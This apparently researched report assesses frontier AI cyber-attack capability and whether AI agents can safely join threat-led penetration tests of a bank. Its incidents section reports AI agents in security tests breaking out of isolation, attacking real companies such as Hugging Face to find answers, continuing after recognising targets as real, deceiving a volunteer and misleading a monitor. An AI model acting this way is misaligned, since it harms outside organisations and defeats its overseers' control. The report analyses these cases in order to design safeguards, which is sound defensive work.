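| Zero Energy | A hardened company network with no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

The figures for Claude Mythos Preview come from a later version of the model. An earlier version completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. Each run was limited to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* notes that the models were still improving when they reached this limit. Some of the failed runs might therefore have succeeded with a higher limit.

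AISI cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so the new result doesn't give a new doubling time. But AISI expected the range to stay difficult for much longer than it did. Thesis9 reports that AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no sign that progress is slowing.

The Zero Energy results AISI published on 1 December cover only OpenAI's models, so they don't show how Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 compares. Anthropic says that in its own cyber tests, its September models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, matched or exceeded Claude Mythos 5. Those tests can't be used to rank Anthropic's models against OpenAI's, but they suggest that more than one developer is making rapid progress.

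### When the network has defenders

None of AISI's three ranges had a security team, human or AI, that could respond to an intruder. In April, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested the effect of adding AI defenders. They put an AI attacker into several simulated networks, first alone and then against AI agents that tightened security settings, watched for intruders and tried to stop them. They tried placing one defender on the attacker's likely path, placing one on every machine, and giving one full control of the network.

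Defenders greatly reduced the attacker's success. On networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag without defenders and none against the most effective arrangement of defenders. In a military exercise, it took all 16 machines without defenders and none with them. But in a simulated enterprise, defenders cut the number of captured machines by only 45% and slowed the attacker to about a third of its speed without them.

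A bank shouldn't expect the same protection. The runs on the 6- and 30-machine networks lasted only an hour, so a defender could succeed by delaying an attacker who would have carried on if given more time. Some of the defenders could also change settings throughout the network within minutes, without checking that customers could still make payments, whereas Lindhafen's analyst had to ask permission to disconnect one gateway. The researchers work mainly for Alias Robotics, a security company, and CYBER RANGES, which sells simulated networks, so they have a commercial interest in showing that ranges need active defenders.

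In the enterprise exercise, a small model defending the network noticed the attacker ten times faster than a much larger model did, but it failed to replace passwords and locked itself out of the systems it was defending. The attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, as many as when nobody was defending them. Lindhafen could similarly detect an attack quickly and still fail to stop it if it bought better alarms without deciding who may act on them.

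*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on eight company-like networks with 156 machines. Some had protective software and honeypots, decoy systems that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. The best system, which used GPT-5.5, solved 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks, or 46.3% with detailed hints. The AI systems sometimes rewrote their attack code to get past the protective software. But they triggered honeypots, left warning signs and got inconsistent results on repeated tests.

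Irregular found a similar weakness in GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than GPT-5.5. Irregular's smaller tests had separate challenges for attacking networks, exploiting flaws and evading detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the first two and 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On longer, multi-stage attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. Attack skills had therefore improved much faster than the ability to hide. However, the three sets contained only 22 challenges in total, so the evasion score is based on only a few tasks.

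Irregular also concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". This seems to contradict AISI's finding that the model succeeded in every completed run on a hardened network. AISI says its results support OpenAI's decision to classify the Astra models as "Critical", OpenAI's highest category of cyber risk. According to OpenAI, a model can qualify by finding and exploiting zero-days in many hardened real-world systems, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is evidence on the second criterion.

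The two findings are compatible because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Irregular used real products, whereas AISI built a network that followed many good practices but had some protections switched off. A bank's payment servers could be better defended than Zero Energy while a forgotten test machine is much worse defended, and an attacker can choose which to try first.

### What criminals have done with AI

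Evidence from real attacks lags behind laboratory tests, and much of it comes from weaker models. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts ends in March 2026, before the release of Claude Mythos Preview. Crisanto and colleagues report that these accounts most commonly used Claude to interfere with security controls so that defenders wouldn't notice an attack. The next most common use was preparation, such as setting up phishing sites. Criminals therefore wanted help with evasion, which is where Irregular found the least improvement.

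Users asked for help with the later stages of an attack less often than with the earlier ones, but these requests increased during the year. Anthropic classed 33% of the users as medium or high risk in the first six months and 56% in the second. The figures cover only people whom Anthropic caught, and they show what those people attempted, not whether they succeeded. They also don't count criminals who used other companies' models or ran open-weight ones.

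Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one person used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to steal more than 150 gigabytes of data from nine Mexican government agencies. The company Gambit Security, cited by Crisanto and colleagues, estimates that Claude Code carried out 75% of the remote hacking. Claude Code worked through information from hundreds of servers, identified valuable targets and adapted exploits to unfamiliar systems within hours.

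The person still directed the campaign, broke into several of the agencies by hand and found ways around Claude's refusals. AI mainly replaced the team of analysts that such a large operation would normally need. The case offers little evidence of how AI would perform against strong defences, since many of the agencies' weaknesses were ordinary.

Later reports describe attackers who let the model do more of the work. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that suspected Chinese state actors reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August. In Booz Allen's tests, a leading model carried out every stage of an attack on a real network. Booz Allen is an American government contractor with a commercial interest in cyber security, and its report calls for faster investment in AI for attack and defence. CrowdStrike's account of the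 October attacks on South Korean banks shows that financial institutions are already targets, but two reported campaigns cannot show how often such attacks succeed.

Some evidence also suggests that the threat has grown more slowly than the models' abilities. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. CrowdStrike did count 89% more AI-enabled attacks in 2025 than in 2024, but some of those attackers may have added AI to attacks they would have made anyway.

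This could mean that safeguards work, that criminals are slow to change their habits, or that some intruders are inside networks undetected, as in the ESRB's espionage scenario. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, so the Centre doesn't assume the calm will last.

Martin says that when models reached real companies' systems during security tests last summer, most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. This should worry banks, because real networks can be easier to enter than the ones researchers build to be difficult.

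### What an attack costs

In July, Bailey listed several reasons why frontier models were not yet a reliable way to attack well-defended institutions. One was that using them at scale could be expensive, which might deter criminals with little money. Cost estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | Model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One run on a simulated company network, whether or not it succeeds | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | about $85 |
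| The same | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | about $46 |
| The same | DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | about $1.19 |
| Median successful run on Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 |
| A full attack chain | Claude Mythos Preview | $5,000 to $10,000 |
| The same | DeepSeek | as little as $50 to $100 |

The first three figures come from AISI, and the last two from research that Crisanto and colleagues cite. All leave out the attacker's own time and the cost of laundering stolen money. A cheap model may also be a less capable attacker. DeepSeek V4-Pro is extremely cheap to run, but it got less far on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is well behind the best models.

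The expected cost of a break-in is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. If a bank's defenders reduced GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate from 100% to 5% and each attempt still cost $168, a break-in would cost the attacker about $3,400 on average. A criminal could steal far more than that from a bank, so the cost of an attack no longer offers much protection on its own.

Each failed attempt also gives the bank a chance to notice the attacker and close the route. The calculation assumes that the bank learns nothing from the first nineteen failures. If the bank ignores its alarms, the attacker can learn from those failures without facing stronger defences. But a bank that investigates its alarms can make the twentieth attempt much harder than the first.

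### Who can get the best models

Bailey also pointed out that only trusted partners could use the most powerful models. That has changed for some of those models. OpenAI now sells GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with safeguards and offers a more permissive version to security specialists it has vetted. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

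That is a big improvement, but the remaining 8.5% matters because an attacker can try again. If every request had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made eight would have about an even chance of getting help at least once. Repeated attempts may get harder, though, because OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter rules to those it considers high-risk. An attack that takes a model fifteen hours also requires far more than one answer, so the attacker would have to get past the safeguards throughout.

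Open-weight models offer a way round this obstacle, after a delay. In July, AISI measured the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It warned then that open-weight models might not match the large improvement that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that one had. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new ranges with stronger security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

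AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held. GPT-6.2 Astra was released in mid-November 2026, so if the gap continues to hold, an open-weight model will match it between about March and June 2027. By the time Lindhafen's red team starts its attack on 16 August 2027, a criminal group might be able to run a model that can defeat a network like Zero Energy, with no developer to refuse requests or close the account. This projection rests on a small number of models, and the next open-weight release could be late or weaker than expected. But the bank's intelligence provider has to describe attackers as they will be in August, so it would be unwise to assume that only states will have such a model.

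### What this means for a well-defended bank

Bailey also questioned whether models could work reliably, persistently and covertly outside a simulation. He warned that these limits might not last, since models had improved faster than many experts expected and AI was already speeding up parts of AI research.

Five months later, the doubts about reliability and persistence look much weaker, because a model completed twelve out of twelve runs in one setting, half of them lasting more than fifteen hours. The doubt about covertness is still better supported. The flat evasion scores, the triggered honeypots and the success of some AI defenders all suggest that alert defenders could still stop many attacks. No published test has put a model as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra against a bank's human security team, so the size of the defenders' advantage is unknown.

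It also depends on defenders acting in time. Lindhafen's analyst took eight days to notice the stolen password, and an agent working as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy could have reached the payment gateway within a day.

Without waiting for better evidence, the NCSC has called the Zero Energy result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). That advice makes sense even if bank defenders prove good at catching AI agents, because it leaves them fewer intruders to catch. Finding out how good they are would require letting an agent attack a network that real analysts are defending.

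## Whether AI agents can safely test live banking systems

A red team would need its own AI agents to fully imitate a fast AI attacker, and a threat-led test would run them on systems that move customers' money. Researchers have run a comparable experiment on a working university network, and no agent left its permitted area, but people watched the agents constantly. In less closely supervised tests this year, models from several developers broke into the systems of real companies.

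### AI agents and human testers on the same network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten security professionals and several AI agents test a large research university's computer science networks, which connected about 8,000 machines. Each tester started with a student's access rights. The researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours' work. They also built their own system, ARTEMIS, in which one AI agent directs a changing team of others, and scored its first ten hours of work.

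The scores reflected how serious each flaw was and how hard it was to find and exploit. The better of two versions of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It reported 11 flaws, nine of them genuine. The other version, which ran entirely on GPT-5, also reported 11, but only six were genuine. Eight of the professionals raised no false alarms.

False alarms would be more troublesome in a threat-led test than at the university, where IT staff could check each report openly. Lindhafen's five-member control team would have to investigate them without alerting the analysts.

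Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional tester. The $18 doesn't include supervision. A researcher watched the agents at all times and could end the session, while a university employee monitored the network. If the researcher were paid as much as a tester, an hour of ARTEMIS would cost $78. One person could watch several agents to save money, but would watch each one less closely.

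The study shows that supervised agents, at least with 2025 models, can work on live systems without straying. It doesn't show how they would fare against defenders who believe an attack is real, because the IT department knew about the test. A university can also tolerate a slow network better than a bank can tolerate slow payments. Lin and colleagues warn that merely scanning a large network can degrade critical services.

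Later studies add detail but do not compare agents with people on a live network. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), an agent took over four of the five machines on a practice network for about $28.50. In a live hacking competition, it completed 10 of 13 machines but neither of the two hardest.

*From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) compared several AI testing systems and found that all of them missed many flaws. Repeated runs found more, but some systems accumulated so many false alarms that repetition could become impractical. An agent's failure to find flaws is therefore only weak evidence that a bank's systems are secure. Poor reports also waste reviewers' time. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how the maintainers of cURL, a widely used networking tool, stopped paying for reports of flaws after being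 overwhelmed by worthless AI-generated ones.

### What failed in the incidents of 2026

Between July and September, four AI developers and AISI disclosed that models had acted against real targets during cyber security tests. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes OpenAI's July case, in which an agent broke out of its isolation, from those at Meta and Anthropic, where configuration errors had given models access to the internet. Google confirmed three cases in September.

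| Case | Isolation | Instructions | The model's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | In place, but the agents broke through it | Some tasks may have had no solution | Failed: agents attacked outsiders to find answers |
| Anthropic (four cases) | Missing by mistake | Wrongly said there was no internet access; set no limits on scope | Failed, to varying degrees |
| Meta (one case) | Missing by mistake | No detailed account in August | Similar to the other companies' cases, according to Meta |
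| Google (three cases) | Missing by mistake | The fictional target had a real company's name | Gemini broke in, then stopped on realising its error |
| AISI | Internet access was deliberate | Didn't rule out targeting outsiders; some tasks wrongly seemed impossible | Failed in 10 of 122 runs |

The OpenAI agents were working on ExploitGym, the exploit benchmark. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they reached the internet through a service the test machines were allowed to use. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of answers. The agents also discussed tasks with one another, although they weren't supposed to be able to communicate. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198, out of 898, that OpenAI's models had never solved.

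Most of these agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the scoring program required more. Some refused to take part. Another hesitated because the attack seemed unauthorised, but went ahead after a different agent gave it permission. In a bank test, only the control team and the test manager can give such permission, so an agent that accepts it from anyone else would be dangerous.

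OpenAI's normal monitoring software wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Instead, an alert on 19 July led to the discovery, nine days after an agent found working Hugging Face logins. An internal team had already seen unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July didn't understand its significance.

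Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases as closer to operational failures than to model failures. The models reached real systems without having to break out of anything. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program that ran on 15 outside systems. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

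By September, after rerunning parts of these tests, Anthropic was more critical of the models. It found that they had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on. Mythos 5 didn't meaningfully change its behavior when given stronger hints that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when given unambiguous proof. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

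In Google's cases, Gemini stopped as soon as it identified the systems it had entered as belonging to real companies, Sabin reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Google said there was no damage and didn't consider the behaviour misaligned, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). The reruns are still a reason for caution about these cases, because a model that stops once may not stop the next time.

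Irregular, which ran tests for all four developers, says one problem lay behind the cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta and some separate ones at OpenAI. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) therefore treats the cases mainly as a failure to manage a supplier. That failure explains how the models got online, but not why some of them carried on. Sabin cites a source who said Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. A bank, its red team and a model provider could just as easily each assume that another had cut off the model's internet access.

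AISI's case is the closest to a live bank test, because AISI deliberately gave the models internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. One agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included unauthorised actions, as did one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents took these actions even though they had the information they needed to solve the task properly.

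Even the lower rate would be too high for a bank. Lindhafen's rewritten attacker profile allows twenty attempts at a time. If one run in 35 goes astray and the runs are independent, there is a 44% chance that at least one of the twenty will. A bank would give its agents clearer instructions and tighter limits than AISI did, so its risk should be lower, but nobody has published a figure for such a test.

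### Which safeguards still work when an action takes seconds

A threat-led test already has an agreed scope, a control team, a power to halt the test, and insurance, all of which these tests lacked. It also produces logs, but the tests that went wrong did too. All of these protections would help with an AI red team, but the rules were written for testers who work slowly enough for people to follow.

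Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly explained which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. But Mythos 5 found reasons to ignore inconvenient evidence, so instructions alone are not enough.

The kill switches that keep testers' tools within the agreed systems would have to be somewhere an AI agent can't change them. Lindhafen could send all the agent's traffic through a single checkpoint that allows connections only to a list of exact network addresses. A list of names would be less reliable, as the cases of mistaken identity showed. Before the test, someone outside the red team should check that the agent can't reach anything else, including through shared services like the one OpenAI's agents exploited.

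The checkpoint would still let an agent use a permitted connection to open another bank's records at Lindhafen's hosting company. The host would therefore also have to restrict the agent's accounts to Lindhafen's data.

Speed is a harder problem for the control team. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July, or roughly 2.4 a minute. An AI red team working at that rate and reporting once a week, the minimum the rules require, would take nearly 25,000 actions between reports. If Lindhafen's control team lead needed twelve minutes to reach the testers on 30 September, the agents would take about 29 more actions first.

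OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a very serious alert is false. At the same average rate, an agent could take about 73 actions in that time. On a payment gateway, software should stop the agent immediately and let people decide afterwards whether to resume. False alarms would interrupt the test, but that would do much less harm than disrupting payments.

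The control team lead can suspend a test without anyone else's approval, so the decision to halt can be made quickly enough. To take effect, the halt must reach every copy of the agent and anything it has left running. AISI's agents left accounts and files online that later agents found and used. Lindhafen would have to cancel the agents' logins as well as shut down the program.

Stopping an agent partway through a test can also do damage. If the agent has changed a gateway setting and planned to change it back a minute later, halting it leaves the wrong setting in place. The bank therefore needs its own way to undo each permitted change, and should practise halting the agent before the attack starts.

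Logs provide evidence, but they protect nobody unless someone reads them in time. Anthropic found its first three cases by searching 141,006 old test runs, and missed the fourth at that stage. By the end of July it had managed to reach two of the affected companies, and neither had noticed anything. Live monitoring would help if it doesn't rely on the agent's own account. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor, like the model, to classify the surroundings as simulated. A bank's monitor should compare each action with the agreed scope, whatever reason the agent gives.

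Threat-led testing also offers a way to handle agents that keep trying when they are stuck. A stuck red team can ask for a leg-up, so Lindhafen could tell its agent to stop and request one after a fixed number of failures. The ExploitGym agents had no such option when a task was impossible. Lindhafen's agent would also need a working command to end the test, which the early version of Opus 4.6 lacked.

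### Human approval and rehearsal on a copy

A person must approve some steps however good the monitoring is, including changing data, entering a system that supports payments, and contacting anyone by phone or email. At the rate recorded at Hugging Face, an AI red team would take about 3,500 actions a day. If one in a hundred needed approval, the control team would receive 35 requests a day and could probably consider each one properly. If one in ten did, it would receive 350, and its members would soon approve them without much thought.

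Waiting for approval also slows the agent down. Lindhafen could therefore let it run freely on a copy of the bank's systems, with invented customers and no outside connection. Many agents could work there at full speed, and the bank would learn which of their actions cause crashes. The red team could then run a slower, safer version of the attack on the live systems to see whether the analysts notice.

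A rehearsal can't prove that the live test will be safe. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, newer Claude models took harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5 itself. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to real settings, because the models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Lindhafen should therefore tell the agent when it is on live systems, and not assume that it will behave as it did on the copy.

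Based on the ARTEMIS study, a closely watched agent could reasonably search a bank's office network for weaknesses and try to move through it. No published study supports letting an agent make its own changes to live payment systems, so human testers should still make those changes. Part of the AI attacker's behavior would then go untested on live systems, but the rehearsal could cover much of it.

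### Who can use the strongest models

A red team also needs a model that will carry out attacks. In the university study, two existing agents refused the task, although ARTEMIS performed it using the same underlying models. A bank can't plan a twelve-week test around a model that may refuse, so testers need either the developer's permission or a model they can run themselves.

Crisanto and colleagues report that, as of September, Anthropic had expanded Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive work, to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The 14 countries they list as additions include seven of the EU's 27 members. JPMorgan Chase was among the first partners, and later members included the New York Stock Exchange and Swift, which carries payment messages between banks. Anthropic planned to offer Claude Mythos 5 more widely through a trusted access programme.

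OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber relies more on checking users' identities. Verified defenders get fewer refusals in authorised security work, while safeguards against harmful use remain. OpenAI also gave selected operators of critical infrastructure a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it had trained mainly to be more permissive rather than more capable. Fewer refusals may help a red team more than a small gain in ability would.

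But approval might not cover every client. A bank may have access to a model for checking its own code, while the red team it hires has none. The developer's misuse monitors may also flag the test as a crime and close the account mid-attack. To prevent that, the control team would have to tell the developer, so one more company would know about the secret test. With a closed model, the passwords and records that the agent reads also pass through the developer's computers, so the contract must specify who may see them and when the developer will delete them.

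Testers outside the favoured countries can also lose access that a developer has granted, as happened under the export controls in June. The American government let 100 vetted American organisations, including banks, use Mythos 5 again before it lifted the restrictions on foreigners. A European red team in the middle of an attack would have had to wait or switch models. European red teams' test plans should therefore name a substitute model and allow time to rehearse with it.

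An open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro is the obvious substitute. Testers can run it on their own machines, so no developer sees the bank's data or can close the account. It is also more realistic for imitating Lindhafen's criminal group, whose profile specifies an open-weight model. Testers without privileged access are at a greater disadvantage when they have to imitate a state that has stolen a better model.

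The drawback is that the red team has to provide all the safeguards itself. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could cut a model's tendency to attack the test infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A small testing company might struggle to build equivalent safeguards, and if it succeeded, its agent would be less aggressive than the attacker it was meant to imitate.

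### Who answers for an agent's damage

Suppose Lindhafen's AI agent accidentally enters a neighbouring bank's system at the hosting company and stops that bank's payments for an hour. Under DORA, Lindhafen remains fully responsible for the effects of its test, so supervisors would turn to it first. Who ultimately pays for the losses would depend largely on Lindhafen's contracts with the red team and the host, and on what went wrong.

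If the red team forgot to restrict the agent's accounts, the case would look like ordinary negligence, which European rules require an external tester's insurance to cover. But if the agent got through a well-built barrier by using a previously unknown flaw, as OpenAI's agents did, the red team could argue that it had taken reasonable care, and a policy limited to misconduct and negligence might not pay. The model provider could also argue that the testers had asked for a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

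The summer's incidents offer little guidance on compensation. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, and has since set requirements for outside partners that test its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* announces a white paper on running such tests securely. In a letter on Meta's case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure, and listed financial systems among those a future model could compromise. Such rules might make accidents rarer, but they wouldn't by themselves determine who pays for the damage.

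Before the test, Lindhafen should therefore agree in its contracts who bears the loss if everyone has been careful, and ask its insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers actions an agent takes without a person's approval. The control team should also keep a record of the agent's instructions, technical limits and approvals, because after an accident this record would show whether anyone had been careless. If no insurer will accept the risk at a reasonable price, the bank has a good reason to limit the agent to the copy.

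## Whether threat-led tests make institutions safer

Adding an AI agent to Lindhafen's red team, or copying the tests for AI developers, is worth the expense only if threat-led tests improve defences. The Bank of England calls CBEST "a highly effective regulatory assessment tool", but this refers to how well it finds weaknesses. There is much less published evidence on whether firms are harder to break into afterwards.

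### What the British tests found

Before 2023, only participating firms received CBEST results, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). The public record of results therefore starts nine years after the scheme began.

The Bank of England counted 469 successful tactics in the 13 tests behind its 2025 findings, about 36 per test. Testers sent emails tailored to employees' jobs, found passwords on shared drives and in configuration files, and moved between systems with ordinary remote-access tools. Their scenarios most often involved a compromised supplier, deceived staff or a malicious insider. The Bank doesn't report how many attempts failed, so the success rate is unknown.

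The table compares these findings with those in the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* and *2023 CBEST thematic*. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

| Area | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching and configuration | Insecure or untested templates and certificates | Inconsistent settings; unpatched systems | Inconsistent settings; unpatched systems |
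| Access control | Poorly protected administrator and service accounts; critical servers without multi-factor authentication | Excessive access rights; passwords in plain text; administrator logins without multi-factor authentication | Excessive access rights; weak passwords, some in plain text |
| Network separation | Too few barriers inside corporate networks | The same; development systems connected to live ones | The same; development systems connected to live ones |
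| Detection and response | Missing logs; too few specialists | Poorly tuned monitoring; failure to contain intruders after detection | Poorly tuned monitoring; unnoticed data theft |
| Staff | Passwords in internal repositories; technical details in job descriptions | Staff deceived by phishing and by requests for passwords or codes | Staff deceived by phishing; helpdesks that barely checked who was calling |

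The last two lists are so alike that American Banker's article on the 2025 findings includes several quotations from the 2024 report.

In 2023, the Bank also described what firms did well. Some security teams removed the attackers before they could affect an important service, and some passwords withstood attempts to crack them. Firms with mature security were more likely to disrupt even the most sophisticated attackers. This suggests that the tests can distinguish strong defences from weak ones, but not that earlier tests had strengthened those firms. The findings for 2024 and 2025 list only weaknesses, so they don't show whether such successes have become more common.

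Firms' scores improved on one measure, how they collect, analyse and distribute threat intelligence. They scored poorly on it in 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 most firms rated it as their strongest area. However, the firms in 2025 were assessing themselves, and they may not have been the same firms as in earlier years.

### Why the same weaknesses keep coming back

The three reports probably describe mostly different firms. If CBEST reaches each important firm about once every three years, a firm tested in 2023 would not be due again until about 2026. The repetition in the table could still mean that firms don't repair what testers find, but it is better evidence that firms waiting for a test haven't acted on other firms' results, which the Bank publishes for that purpose.

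The categories are also broad. If a bank cuts the number of accounts with excessive access rights from 400 to 20, it is much safer, but a red team that finds one of the remaining 20 will report the same finding as before.

More direct evidence of failed repairs comes from Japan, where no law requires threat-led tests. *Study on the effective conduct of TLPT by financial institutions* (Kitahara, 2025) draws on inspections and interviews at Japan's Financial Services Agency. Some institutions test every year and get the same findings each time, probably because they repair only the tested system and the next red team attacks a different one. Some security departments stopped telling senior managers about serious weaknesses because the weaknesses resembled earlier ones.

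Unlike European authorities, Japan's supervisor doesn't oversee individual tests, so European banks may do better. Still, the Bank of England warned in 2025 that "tactical fixes alone are insufficient". It advised firms to look for root causes, check that fixes work, and involve risk managers and internal auditors. In its July letter to banks, the ECB warned that old weaknesses could become more serious as threats change, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB calls significant institutions to draft an action plan*. That warning covers all kinds of supervisory findings, so it doesn't show how banks handle the results of threat-led tests. The Bank of England's 2025 report doesn't give the share of findings that firms have fixed.

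Both explanations are probably partly right: the tests find real faults, and some firms repair the example instead of the cause.

### What Europe has learned so far

By April 2023, authorities and institutions in the EU had carried out over 100 TIBER tests, according to the ECB's *More than 100 TIBER tests conducted* (2023). That number indicates how widely the voluntary scheme had spread but doesn't measure its effects.

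Danish institutions have run threat-led tests voluntarily since 2019. Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a summary of a seminar held in March, reports an official's view that the tests had improved resilience at technical, organisational and strategic levels and had helped senior managers understand what was at stake. The official also thought that other critical sectors could benefit from such tests. Danmarks Nationalbank, the central bank that runs the programme, likewise credits it with strengthening the companies tested. Both the official and the bank know the tests well, but an authority has reason to judge its own programme favourably.

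The compulsory tests are too new to provide much evidence. By the time of the seminar, authorities had notified around 80 banking groups, and the ECB had set up a team in 2025 to oversee the tests of significant banks. If those tests take as long as Lindhafen's, a group notified in March 2026 will receive its attestation in the summer of 2027. *DORA Threat-Led-Penetration-Tests Q1 2026* (2026), an early account from Germany on the business site MyBusinessFuture, identifies threat intelligence as the bottleneck. This is plausible because the ECB's guidance allows the intelligence provider only four to six weeks, but one trade article is weak evidence.

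Academic support for threat-led tests so far rests more on how they work than on what happened after them. Mroczka and Piekutowski hypothesised that the tests make financial institutions more resilient, and concluded that their analysis, based on legal comparison, existing literature and their own professional experience, confirmed this. Their main reason is that closely imitating a real attack gives an institution a more accurate picture of its security. This is a good argument that the tests help institutions assess their security, but the assessment helps only if they act on it. The article doesn't compare incidents before and after tests, or between tested and untested institutions.

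### Whether tested firms suffer fewer incidents

Comparing tested institutions with untested ones would be difficult because authorities select large, well-connected institutions for testing, and attackers also prefer these. A tested bank might therefore suffer more attacks than an untested one even if the test had helped it. It might also report more of them, because a bank that has learned to spot intruders will notice some it would previously have missed.

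The ESAs' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counted 3,383 major incidents at EU financial institutions, of which 10% concerned cyber security. The authorities suggest this low share reflects effective safeguards, but they don't separate tested institutions from the rest. About a third of the cyber incidents involved floods of traffic meant to make a service unavailable. Threat-led tests offer little practice against these, because testers aren't allowed to deliberately interrupt a critical function.

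The ESAs also cite a European Banking Authority survey in which the share of banks reporting at least one successful attack that caused a major incident fell from 35% to 28%. The tests may have contributed to the fall, but attacks also became less frequent, and the share had been rising since 2023, when voluntary tests were already well established.

Comparing one bank before and after its test avoids the selection problem, but the way incidents are recorded has changed. In 2025, the ECB replaced its own system for reporting cyber incidents with DORA's, so older and newer figures may not measure the same things. In the new data, about 15% of the year's major incidents had no final report by the cut-off date, and some institutions entered dates in the field for the amount of money recovered.

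Even with perfect data, a study would need many banks to detect the effect of testing. Suppose that 28% of untested banks suffer a serious successful attack each year and that testing reduces this to 21%. By the usual statistical standard, a study would need nearly 600 tested and 600 untested banks, observed for a year, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. If testing halved the risk, the study would still need about 130 banks in each group. Authorities could observe fewer banks for longer, but attackers' methods would change in the meantime.

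### Cost and the supply of testers

Kitahara identifies cost and the fear of disrupting live systems as the main causes of poor tests in Japan, but gives no figures. In the university experiment with AI agents, a professional tester cost about $60 an hour. At that rate, three people working full time for twelve weeks would cost about $86,000. This is a rough lower bound, because it excludes planning, reports, threat intelligence, insurance and the bank's own staff, and experienced red-teamers may charge more.

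Some Japanese institutions saved money by leaving out the threat intelligence or the assessment of the defenders. That left them with something close to an ordinary penetration test, which they risked treating as proof that they could withstand a real attacker.

Supervisors reply that a common framework spares banks duplicate tests. The ECB argues this for TIBER-EU, and Danmarks Nationalbank's *TIBER-DK/TLPT* argues it for the Danish version. But each test still costs as much as before.

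Demand for testers is rising. If 80 banking groups each need a test every three years, they will need about 27 tests a year, compared with the voluntary scheme's average of roughly 20 a year across the whole EU between 2018 and April 2023. A red team spends about 18 weeks planning, attacking and reporting on each test, so it can complete perhaps two a year, and the 80 groups would need about 14 teams.

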